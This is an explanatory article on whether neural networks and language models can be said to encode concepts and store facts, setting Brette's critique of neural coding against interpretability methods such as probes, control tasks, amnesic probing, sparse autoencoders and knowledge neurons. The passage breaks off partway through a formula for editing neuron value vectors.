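# Do neural networks encode concepts and facts? The criticisms by Brette, Hase et al. and Niu et al.

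## What it means to say that a network encodes something

Neuroscientists commonly say that a neuron in the visual cortex encodes the orientation of a bar. Researchers who study language models, the AI systems that produce text by predicting the next word or piece of a word, commonly say that a model stores the fact that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. The claim about the neuron is based on a procedure that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel made famous around 1960. The experimenter places an electrode beside a cell in an animal's visual cortex, shows the animal bars of light at different angles, and counts the spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire) at each angle. The cell fires most at one angle and less as the bar turns away from it. The claim about Ottawa is based on a different sort of test. Someone types "The capital of Canada is", the model continues with "Ottawa", and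 researchers run further experiments to identify parts of the network that the answer seems to depend on.

Researchers dispute how much the words "encode" and "store" add to these observations. The neuroscientist Romain Brette argued in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018) that talk of neural codes misleads people about how brains work. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published his article in 2019 with 27 commentaries. In 2023, Peter Hase and three co-authors reported that finding where a language model stores a fact does not tell you where to change it. In 2024, Jingcheng Niu and colleagues argued that what researchers had found in such models was not knowledge. Together, the three papers do not show that networks encode nothing, and knowing what an encoding claim contains helps explain why.

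### Correspondence, representation, causality

Brette begins with Morse code, an undisputed example of a code. Each letter has its own sequence of dots and dashes, so there is a *correspondence* between signal and letter, and one can work out the letter from the signal. The signal also *represents* the letter to the receiving operator, who knows the code. Finally, the signal is part of a chain of *causes*, in which the sender's letter produces the clicks and the clicks produce what the operator writes down.

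Many things correspond to each other without one encoding the other. Rain varies with atmospheric pressure, and you could make a fair guess at the pressure from a record of rainfall, but Brette remarks that climate scientists do not ask how rain encodes atmospheric pressure. Nobody receives the rain as a message about pressure. A barometer's needle also moves with the pressure, and almost the only difference is that someone built the barometer to be read and someone reads it.

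Correspondence also lacks a direction. Its usual measure is Claude Shannon's mutual information,

I(S;R) = H(S) − H(S|R),

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the stimulus S and H(S|R) is the uncertainty that remains once the response R is known. The quantity is symmetric: I(S;R) = I(R;S). In bits, then, the bar tells you as much about the cell's firing as the firing tells you about the bar. Still, nobody says that bars encode firing rates. What rules this out is the order of causes, since the bar produces the firing.

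The electrode experiment establishes the correspondence. It also establishes half of the causal chain, from angle to firing, because the experimenter chose the angles and the firing followed. It doesn't show whether anything further along in the brain uses the firing as a sign of orientation, and so whether the firing represents orientation *for* anything but the scientist with the electrode. In *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, a commentary on Brette's article, Barack and Jaegle (2019) say that he grants correspondence but rejects both representation and causality for the neural code. They disagree with both rejections, though their reply addresses only causality. Specialists haven't settled what "representation" requires. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) were still clarifying the term six years after Brette's article, in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*,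 which appeared in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* only in 2026.

AI researchers adopted the verb "encode" mostly without the argument about it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model, and warned that a single unit may "spuriously appear to encode a single, simple concept" when it encodes something far more complex. They advised researchers to test such claims on several data sets. This is good advice for working out which property the activity corresponds to, but they did not question the word "encode" itself. Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024) is about loose vocabulary in research on the insides of language models. It examines "mechanistic", "explanation", "feature" and "illusion", but not "encode", which it uses in passing.

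### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Claims about stored facts concern particular parts of that design. The numbers below are for GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers have often used for experiments on stored facts. Newer models are larger and differ in detail.

The model first cuts its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers, and adds another vector that marks the token's position in the text. The vectors then pass through 48 *layers*. Each layer adds its result to the vector at each position, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the initial vector and the contributions of all the layers so far. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model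 scores the vector at the final position against a vector for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. If the vector at the final position best matches the vector for "Ottawa", then "Ottawa" is the most probable next token.

Each layer adds to the stream twice. One addition comes from *attention*, the part that moves information between token positions. At each position, attention assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them. In "The capital of Canada is", the model makes its prediction from the vector at "is". Without attention, that vector would contain no information about which country the sentence is about.

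The other addition comes from the *MLP layer* (for "multilayer perceptron"; many papers say "feed-forward network" or FFN), which processes every position separately. It has two matrices of weights with 6,400 units between them. Leaving out some minor terms, and writing x for the vector at one position, the layer computes

h = σ(W_in x), then m = W_out h,

and adds m to the stream. The function σ acts on each unit by itself and holds negative values close to zero. One row of W_in therefore settles which patterns in x switch a given unit on, and one column of W_out settles what the unit contributes when it is on. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the columns of W_out, the whole output is a weighted sum:

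m = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h₆₄₀₀v₆₄₀₀.

When papers on stored facts speak of "neurons", they usually mean these units, of which GPT-2 XL has 48 × 6,400, or 307,200.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "encoding" but criticises the word "neuron". It argues that the comparison with biology led people to treat artificial neurons as real objects without justification, and that the comparison with vectors in physics led them to assume, also without justification, that each position in a hidden vector means something. The complaint about positions is largely fair for the residual stream. You could rotate all the vectors in the stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and, some details of normalisation aside, get a model that behaves identically, so none of the 1,600 numbers has a privileged meaning. You can't do this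 with MLP units, because σ acts on each one separately. It is therefore sensible to ask whether a particular MLP unit stands for something, although this doesn't show that any of them does.

### Activations and weights

The vectors x, h and m consist of *activations*, the values that units take while the network processes a particular input. Replacing "Canada" with "France" in the input changes the activations from that word onward. The entries of W_in and W_out, and of the matrices inside attention, are *weights*. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input.

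A network can carry information in its activations that is not stored in its weights. Suppose a prompt tells a story in which Canada has moved its government to Toronto, and the model then completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Toronto". That information came from the prompt, and attention carried it to the position where the model produced its answer. It existed only in the activations of that run. The weights did not change, so a fresh prompt without the story will bring back "Ottawa".

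In a brain, activations correspond roughly to spikes, and weights to synapses (the connections between neurons). The claim about visual cortex is about spikes, as is most of what Brette says about neural codes. The claim about Ottawa is about weights, so an objection to one claim does not automatically apply to the other.

To study stored facts in bulk, researchers write each as a *fact triple* of subject, relation and object, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa). The usual notation, which *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) follows, is (s, r, o) for the original fact and (s, r, o*) for the altered fact that a researcher wants the model to give instead, such as (Canada, capital, Toronto). Researchers give the model a prompt containing the subject and relation, and test whether it produces the object. The same paper shows how settled the claim that models store facts has become. It looks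 for the relevant neurons in MLP layers because these "carry abundant information and knowledge", and cites earlier work for the choice.

Representing facts as triples is convenient, but it assumes that knowing the capital of Canada is a separate item in a long list. Someone who knows that Ottawa is the capital can usually also say which country Ottawa is the capital of, and that Toronto is not the capital. The notation does not specify how much of this a model must get right to count as having the fact.

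Claims about storage also need a different kind of evidence. In the experiment with the bar, the experimenter varies the property and watches the activity. But the fact that Ottawa is the capital stays the same from one prompt to the next, and so do the weights, so a researcher studying a single fact in a single trained model can't measure a correlation between the two. The researcher can instead vary the prompt and watch the activations, which shows something about recall, or change an activation or a weight and watch the answer. Saphra and Wiegreffe count being able to intervene this way as an advantage over work on the human brain. Neuroscientists do stimulate and silence cells, but they cannot set every value in the system at will and run it again. But Saphra and Wiegreffe also observe that current work under the name "mechanistic interpretability", which set out to reverse-engineer the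 computations inside networks, rarely refers to causality.

When the claim is that a network's weights encode a fact, there are two further questions that Brette's analysis of coding does not cover. One is *location*, or whether particular components hold the fact. The other is *generality*, or whether what those components hold works across the situations in which someone who knew the fact could use it.

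### What each criticism attacks

Brette accepts that firing correlates with orientation but denies that this shows the firing represents orientation for the brain. He argues that the meaning of a spike count depends on experimental details that the count does not carry, and that causes in the brain run in loops, whereas a code requires a linear chain of causes. He concludes that coding cannot be a valid basis for theories of brain function. He has not softened this view since. His 2026 book, *The Brain, In Theory*, has a chapter on neural codes, and *Romain Brette reveals fundamental flaws in commonly assumed neuroscience concepts* (Middlebrooks, 2026) is an interview in which he argues that information, representation, computation and prediction also fall short as explanations of cognition.

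Hase, Mohit Bansal, Been Kim and Asma Ghandeharioun make a much narrower criticism in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Many researchers had assumed that the place to change a fact is the place where one finds it. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption and it failed; *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025) describes their result as a lack of correlation between localisation and editing success. They do not deny that models store facts, and someone could accept their whole result and still believe that a few middle MLP layers store the fact that Ottawa is the capital of Canada.

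Niu, Andrew Liu, Zining Zhu and Gerald Penn, in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024), object to the description. They grant that researchers can find MLP units that affect whether a model produces "Ottawa", but they deny that the contents of those units should be called knowledge. They prefer the term "token expression patterns", meaning patterns that govern which tokens the model produces. Brette also accepts a finding but rejects the stronger term for it, in his case because he requires a reader for whom the activity means something. Niu and colleagues require the effect to persist when the question is reworded or reversed, and their argument does not involve a reader.

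Some authors have come close to connecting these debates. *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* (Santoro, Hill and colleagues, 2019), a commentary on Brette's article by six researchers then at DeepMind, argues that the coding metaphor is an insufficient guide for building an AI that learns to reach short- and long-term goals in a changing environment. This argument concerns design rather than what a trained network contains, and it came before the experiments on stored facts. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) applies lessons from neuroscience to probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. A search found no author who connects Brette's argument to the results of Hase or of Niu, so the link made here is this reference's own. The link has limits, because Brette was writing about spikes in living brains, and the other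 two papers are about what is in the weights of a machine that anyone can stop, alter and run again.

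## Whether the objection holds for concepts in artificial networks

Brette's objection to neural codes is that activity can correspond to a property without representing it for the brain or playing the causal part that a code requires. Researchers can record and overwrite every activation in an artificial network, so they can test a language model for correspondence, representation and causal role separately. The claims discussed here are about concepts and grammatical categories, which researchers look for in activations rather than weights.

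### What a probe measures

The usual test for correspondence is the probe. Suppose you want to know whether the activations in some layer distinguish nouns from verbs. You run the model over a few thousand sentences that linguists have already annotated, save the vector at each word, and train a small classifier to predict the annotation from the vector. The model's own weights stay as they are. Then you test the classifier on sentences it has not seen. The simplest sort, a linear probe, computes

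p = softmax(Ah + b),

where h is the saved vector, A and b are the probe's own weights, and the softmax function turns scores into a probability for each label.

When the probe does well, researchers commonly report that the layer encodes part of speech. What they have established is a lower bound on mutual information, as Harding explains in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). Let Z be the property and L the probe's expected loss, which measures how badly its probabilities fit the true labels. Then

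I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − L.

If a probe predicts a property from a network's activations with low loss, the activations carry a certain amount of information about that property. Rain carries information about atmospheric pressure in the same sense, so by Brette's standard, carrying information is not enough to make the activations a code.

In a network, the bound is also very easy to satisfy. A sentence largely determines the parts of speech of its words, so any activations that preserve the sentence also preserve the parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information about the input. High accuracy might then be due to the probe's training. The network cannot add information about the property, since it computes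 the activations from the sentence. It can only make the property easier to extract, which accuracy alone measures poorly.

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to give the same probe a second, meaningless task. For part of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random number from 1 to 45, to match the 45 tags in the real task. If "dog" draws 17, then 17 is the right answer for "dog" wherever it occurs. A probe can only succeed at this *control task* by recognising each word and memorising its number. They define

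selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe on its first layer scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the control task's random labels, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's success is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe learned arbitrary labels almost as well. When they cut the hidden layer to ten units, accuracy on the real task was almost unchanged at 97.2 per cent, while accuracy on the control task fell to 80.6 per cent.

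Hewitt and Liang also probed a version of ELMo in which the layers that process context had random weights, though the word vectors were trained. The linear probe reached 96.3 per cent accuracy on this version and 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second trained layer, so on accuracy alone, training that layer seems to have achieved almost nothing. The difference in selectivity was larger, at 20.6 for the random weights and 31.4 for the trained layer. Their explanation is that a probe on the random network relies on the identity of each word, which is harder to recover from the second trained layer, so a probe there has to use something that training added.

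The control-task method assumes that activations can't already carry the answer to a random task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.48 per cent on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested otherwise. The control labels depend on word identity, which is present in the activations, so a control task partly measures how easily a probe can identify the word.

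Selectivity has nonetheless remained a standard check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This claims too much, because Hewitt and Liang's control guards against memorising words, and a probe can take other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) provides an example. The researchers patched in internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning and trained probes to distinguish the states that recovered the right answer from those that didn't. Earlier states succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting how far along the reasoning a state came from. Because the researchers knew about this shortcut, they could control for it by training control probes on labels shuffled among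 states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, where an AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Removing a property and watching the output

No matter how good the controls are, a probe shows only that a property can be read off the activations, not that the model uses it. To test that fairly directly, one can remove the property and see whether the output gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*.

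They began with a linear probe for some property, say whether a word begins a phrase. Such a probe picks out a direction w in the space of activations along which the two classes differ. They then subtracted from every activation its component along that direction. With w scaled to length 1, this is

h′ = h − (w·h)w,

after which the direction w tells you nothing, because w·h′ is always zero. A fresh probe will usually find another direction that still carries some of the property. They repeated the procedure until no linear probe did more than one percentage point better than always guessing the commonest label. Then they had BERT's output layer predict words from what was left.

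Removing anything from the activations may do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. To see whether the lost property accounted for the loss in accuracy, they gave the true labels back to the model and retrained the output layer. The table gives their main results, all in percentages except the number of directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly.

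| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, random directions removed | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
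| Start of phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Coarse part of speech passes the test. Removing it lowered the model's accuracy by about 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by fewer than five. The errors are also consistent with a loss of part-of-speech information. In a version of the experiment with the target words hidden, accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78.0 to 4.3 per cent, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9 to 34.3. In one case, BERT replaced "and" with the verb "rotate".

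A probe could find the starts and ends of phrases in BERT's last layer well above chance, yet removing that information left word prediction very slightly better than before. A researcher with only the probe results would have said that the layer encodes phrase boundaries. Brette's objection to neural codes holds here, because the layer's activity did correspond to phrase boundaries, but nothing after that layer seems to have needed the information.

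The 87-point fall that Elazar and colleagues report for grammatical role is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had to remove 738 directions from vectors of 768 numbers. Removing 738 random directions produced a fall of almost 82 points. Their finding that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance to the model is also weak by itself, since it compares only six properties. The contrast between part of speech and phrase boundaries is more persuasive.

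The word "unused" also needs qualifying. In the experiment in the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it had little need for grammar, whereas its training mostly consisted of guessing hidden words. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, removing phrase starts lowered BERT's score by 0.8 of a point and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, both more than removing random directions. BERT may also have used the boundaries in earlier layers. With the words hidden, phrase starts mattered most in layers 5 and 7 of 12, and phrase ends in layer 6. Finally, the method removes only what a linear probe can find, and Harding notes that a non-linear probe can still recover the property afterwards. The result for phrase starts therefore shows only that, when BERT predicts visible words, whatever comes after the last layer doesn't depend on the linearly readable form of the property,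 which is a much narrower claim than that BERT ignores phrases.

### Later layers as the reader

Brette suspects that talk of neural codes assumes a little person in the brain who reads them. In *Codes, communication and cognition*, a commentary on Brette's article, Harnad (2019) agrees that a receiver in the head who deciphers signals would be a homunculus. But he thinks Brette is arguing to people who already agree with him, and that Alan Turing's account of computation already shows how to do without a homunculus.

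In a transformer, for example, if an MLP unit in a middle layer has a row of W_in that lies along a direction separating nouns from verbs, the unit switches on for nouns and changes what later layers receive. The unit does not have to understand what a noun is, only to respond differently to nouns in a way that affects the output. Each such step is far simpler than the ability being explained, and the chain ends when the model produces a token, so there is no regress.

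Harding bases her account of representation on this arrangement. She splits the network at a chosen point into an encoder (the layers up to it) and a decoder (the layers after it), and proposes three criteria for saying that the activations h between them represent a property Z. The activations must carry *information* about Z, the system must *use* that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to *misrepresent* Z. She offers these criteria as building blocks that most philosophical theories of representation would include in some form, and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

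The possibility of error distinguishes a telegraph operator, who can send the wrong letter, from rain, which cannot be mistaken about the pressure. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises the problem of error for theories that rest on information alone. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense, a state carries the information that something is true only if it is true, so no state can carry false information.

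Harding describes a hypothetical experiment in which BERT, trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." BERT may have mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, researchers would first train probes to identify parts of speech from the activations at some layer. If the probes succeed, the layer bears information about part of speech.

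For use, one would change the activations so as to blur the noun–verb distinction while leaving everything else in place, and see whether BERT's judgements get worse. Harding states both conditions in terms of probes. Write a(h) for the altered activation, g_Z for a probe that reads part of speech, and g_Y for a probe that reads some other property Y. The alteration must make the probe for part of speech less certain,

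H(g_Z(a(h))) > H(g_Z(h)),

and must leave the probe for any other property about where it was,

D_KL(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0,

where D_KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For misrepresentation, one would push the activation for "waltzes" towards "noun", again leaving the rest alone. If BERT now assigns the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the proposed explanation holds up for that layer. If nothing improves, "it took 'waltzes' for a verb" was a plausible story about BERT with no support from that layer.

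A real experiment on Othello-GPT comes close to meeting the criteria. Othello-GPT, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* uses as its case study, is a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without ever showing it a board. Using probes, the researchers could read from its activations which squares were occupied and by which colour. When they altered the activations so that a probe's output showed a different disc on some square, the model's predicted moves shifted towards those that would be legal on the altered board. The model then behaved as though a disc were somewhere it wasn't. This is an error about the board, although the researchers caused it deliberately.

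Harding's tests are hard to carry out fully. Nobody knows how the later layers extract part of speech, or whether they do it in a single way, so she uses probes as stand-ins and requires the result to hold for every probe that could plausibly resemble what those layers do. She does not specify which probes those are. Her requirement that nothing else change is even harder to meet, because researchers can only check the properties they have thought of, and different properties often share directions. The procedure in *Amnesic Probing* is imprecise by this standard, because it erases a property completely when making it less distinct would be enough, and it may erase other properties too. Swapping in activations from a second sentence that differs only in the relevant property avoids some of these problems. However, this works only if the model represents the second sentence correctly, which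 is in doubt in the case of "waltzes".

Other philosophers have objected to the criteria themselves. *Representation in large language models* (2025) criticises Harding for tying representation to a particular task, because a finding about grammar judgements then doesn't show in general what the activations represent when the model does something else. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, it argues. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which concerns beliefs rather than grammar, finds that criterion redundant for its purposes. It requires accuracy and use, which roughly match Harding's first two criteria, and adds coherence and uniformity, since beliefs should fit together logically and a model should represent them in the same way across subjects. Both papers keep information and use,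 the two criteria that experiments have tested, so the dispute over misrepresentation has so far made little difference to how anyone reads the results.

### Directions and sparse autoencoders

Probes test for properties that researchers choose in advance. Many would rather discover a model's concepts without choosing them first, and the obvious way to begin is to see what activates single units. A problem with this method is *polysemanticity*, where one unit responds to several unrelated things, such as a kind of punctuation and the names of birds.

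A common explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than units. In a space of 1,600 dimensions, only 1,600 directions can be mutually perpendicular, but far more can be nearly so. If the network assigns each concept its own direction, and few concepts are active at any moment, the overlapping directions interfere little with one another. Each unit then helps represent many concepts. This view implies that researchers should look for directions, with the strength of a concept in an activation x given by d·x for some direction d. Adding a positive multiple of d to x should then make the model behave as though the concept were more strongly present.

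*Sparse autoencoders* are a method for finding such directions without labels. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input. This kind takes an activation x and computes

f = ReLU(W_e x + b), then x̂ = W_d f,

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and f has many more entries than x. Its training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|.

The first term makes the copy x̂ accurate, and the second keeps most entries of f at zero. Each activation becomes a sum of a few columns of W_d. Researchers call each entry of f, with its column, a *feature*. To name a feature, they collect the passages that activate it most and look for what those passages have in common, or ask a language model to do it.

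Naming a feature in this way relies on correspondence, as the electrode experiment does. Saphra and Wiegreffe class sparse autoencoders as probes that learn without labels, and say that the old criticisms of probes also apply to sparse autoencoders, including the lack of causal grounding. They add that the method assumes both that concepts are linear and that sparsity emerges naturally in the network.

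Experiments from 2025 partly support these worries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. An automated procedure rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Text has a lot of structure, and random layers preserve much of it, so a feature that responds neatly to some topic may reflect the text rather than anything the model learned. The finding resembles Hewitt and Liang's 2019 result with random weights in ELMo.

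In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether features at least make it easier to detect a given concept. They compared probes that read features with ordinary probes on the raw activations, under difficult conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels. The features gave no consistent advantage.

The best evidence against the objection comes from changing a network's features and observing its output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied the model Claude 3.5 Haiku using a method related to the sparse autoencoder. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found features active between the question and the answer that they labelled as Texas. When they replaced these with California features from another prompt,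 the model answered "Sacramento". The labels predicted the specific effect of changing the features, and correspondence alone would not lead you to expect that. The paper also reports that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

These results are compatible. Heap and colleagues show that a readable label is no evidence that a feature affects the model's output, while Lindsey and colleagues show that some features affect it in ways that fit their labels. So we should say that a feature "represents" something only after someone has changed it and observed the output. Kantamneni and colleagues' result mainly weakens the hope that autoencoders find the model's own concepts. If they did, we would expect probes to work better on those concepts than on raw activations.

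### Which of Brette's points survive

Brette objects that causes in the brain run in loops, whereas a code requires a linear chain from the property to the reader. This does not apply to a single pass through a transformer, because each layer receives only what earlier layers have produced. A partial loop appears when the model writes a long text, since each token it produces becomes part of its next input. But a researcher can still stop the process at any token and examine one pass by itself.

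Santoro and colleagues drew attention to this kind of access in 2019 but still concluded that codes are an insufficient guide for building AI. Their main example was AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beat leading human players at Go. Its designers specified its goals and how it would plan and learn, and none of this depended fundamentally on ideas from neural coding. Santoro and colleagues also argued that explaining how internal responses arise from given stimuli treats the stimuli as a fixed collection, whereas an agent's decisions determine what it observes next.

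Neither argument shows that trained networks lack representations. Santoro and colleagues say that researchers can usefully analyse an agent's representations after the fact, whether or not these meet Brette's criteria for codes. Even if AlphaGo's designers had no need to think about codes, the finished program could still contain a code for some feature of the board. The point about agents applies only weakly to a language model learning from text people have already written, but more strongly once the model starts to act, because its inputs may then differ from those used to train a probe.

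Brette points out that the meaning of a spike count depends on details of the experiment, and of the difficulties he raises, this is the one that artificial networks do least to remove. Harding reaches much the same conclusion mathematically. A single activation on its own has no mutual information with anything, because a quantity that never varies can't reduce uncertainty. It carries information about, say, nouns only as a member of a set of activations, and the researcher chooses the set by choosing the sentences. With other sentences, the same unit may seem to stand for something else, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT.

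The choice of labels also matters. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on Othello-GPT to classify discs as black or white, and the probes did poorly. A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on the same network to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these probes did well. Their categories seem closer to how the network represents the board than black and white, which came from the people who described the game.

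Interventions reduce this dependence, because the later layers have fixed weights and process an activation the same way whatever the researcher calls it. But the researcher still has to choose which inputs to intervene on and which output to measure. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from each layer of BERT in turn to see where it mattered. With the target words hidden, it mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could extract it accurately only towards the last layers. With the words visible, it mattered most at layer 11, even though the weights and the property were the same.

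## How facts came to be assigned to particular weights

Probes and sparse autoencoders read activations, but the claim that a model stores the capital of Canada is about its weights. This idea came from tests of models' behaviour. In 2019, Fabio Petroni and colleagues gave BERT sentences with a blank in place of the answer and found that it could recall many facts without extra training. Since the prompts didn't contain the answers, they must have come from the weights. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers proposed increasingly specific accounts of which weights were responsible.

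### MLP layers as key-value memories

A key-value memory is a list of paired keys and values. It compares an input with every key and returns a mixture of the values, in which those with the best-matching keys count most. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), Vaswani and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a transformer's MLP layer can be interpreted this way. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues investigated what such memories contain. MLP layers were an obvious place to look because they hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights.

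Leaving out minor terms, Geva and colleagues write the layer as

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V.

Here K is the matrix W_in, V is W_out with its rows and columns swapped, and f is the function σ. Each MLP unit is one key-value pair. Its *key* is a row of K, the pattern that switches the unit on, and its *value* is the corresponding row of V, the vector that the unit adds in proportion to its activation.

This algebra would also hold for a layer with random weights. To find out what activates the keys in a trained model, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys per layer, and sampled ten keys from each layer. They computed each key's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training text. For example, the prefixes of "I love dogs" are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". A graduate student then read the 25 prefixes that activated each key most and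 noted any pattern that occurred in at least three of them.

The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. One key in layer 13 responded to text that stops partway through a range of times, such as "Worldwide, most tornadoes occur in the late afternoon, between 3 pm and 7". In the first nine layers the patterns were mostly superficial, often a shared last word. In higher layers they were more often about a topic, such as television programmes.

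To interpret a value, Geva and colleagues scored it against the vocabulary, as the model does with its final vector, and noted the highest-scoring token. Their opening illustration pairs a key that responds to descriptions of a period of time ending in "a" with a value that favours the word "while". Some real pairs matched nearly as well. One value in layer 15 favoured "each", and 68 per cent of the 50 texts that most activated its key continued with "each". But in layers 1 to 10, the value's top token almost never matched the next word of the text that most activated the key. From layer 11 the rate of agreement rose to 3.5 per cent, far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance but still low.

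These patterns are very different from facts such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa). The tendency of "each" to follow "resemble" is a regularity of English, and the evidence about keys is a correspondence between activations and text, much like the evidence from a probe. Geva and colleagues also found that a typical input activated hundreds of pairs in each layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single pair. These results give little reason to expect each fact to have its own pair.

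Researchers still use the key-value view and still associate it with knowledge. For example, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents "a knowledge retrieval module" as one interpretation of the feed-forward layer.

### Knowledge neurons

Research moved from patterns to facts in 2021, when Dai, Dong and colleagues proposed in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* that a few MLP units in BERT express each fact. They called these units *knowledge neurons*. To find them, they gave BERT a prompt with a blank and scored how much each unit contributed to the probability of the right answer.

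Take the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___". Let w̄ be a unit's normal activation on this prompt, and let P(w) be the probability of "Dublin" if someone sets the unit to w instead. The unit's score is

Attr = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα,

where P′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the activation. This method, *integrated gradients*, raises the unit from zero to its normal activation and adds up the changes in probability along the way. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps. Its exact value is P(w̄) − P(0). To take invented numbers, if "Dublin" has a probability of 0.42 when the unit is at its normal activation and 0.30 when the unit is at zero, the unit scores 0.12.

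A unit could score well on one prompt because it responds to the word "capital" or to the grammar of the sentence rather than to the fact. Dai and colleagues assumed that units expressing the fact would score well whatever the prompt's wording, so they used several wordings, nearly nine per relation on average. For each wording, they kept the units that scored more than 20 per cent of the highest score. They then kept only the units that passed for more than 70 per cent of the wordings, and raised or lowered this second threshold in steps of five percentage points until an average of two to five units remained.

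Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, out of the 36,864 MLP units in BERT. Niu and colleagues (2024) summarise the claim as two to five neurons holding a fact. But Dai and colleagues chose that range in advance and adjusted their filter to reach it, so the small number is not itself a discovery about BERT.

Dai and colleagues tested the neurons by changing their activations. Setting the activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03 per cent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17 per cent. These are relative changes, so a 29 per cent fall would take a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36. For comparison, they did the same to units chosen only for being highly active. Setting those activations to zero lowered the probability by 1.47 per cent, and doubling them lowered it by 1.27 per cent.

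The zeroing result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score used to select the neurons already measures how much probability the answer loses when a neuron is set to zero. Neurons with high scores were therefore likely to pass. The selection did not guarantee the result of doubling the activations, or that of a further test on sentences from the web. In that test, the neurons had an average activation of 0.485 when the text contained both the subject and the (hidden) answer, and 0.019 when it contained only the subject. The neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to a sentence calling Dublin the "capital and largest city of Ireland", but much less to one calling Dublin the country's most iconic destination, although both sentences name the same two places.

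This suggests that the neurons have something to do with the relation. The overlap between facts also suggests this, since two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. Some of the neurons that the method assigns to (Ireland, capital, Dublin) may therefore have more to do with capitals in general than with Ireland.

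Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by altering the value vectors of these neurons:

v ← v − t + 8t′,

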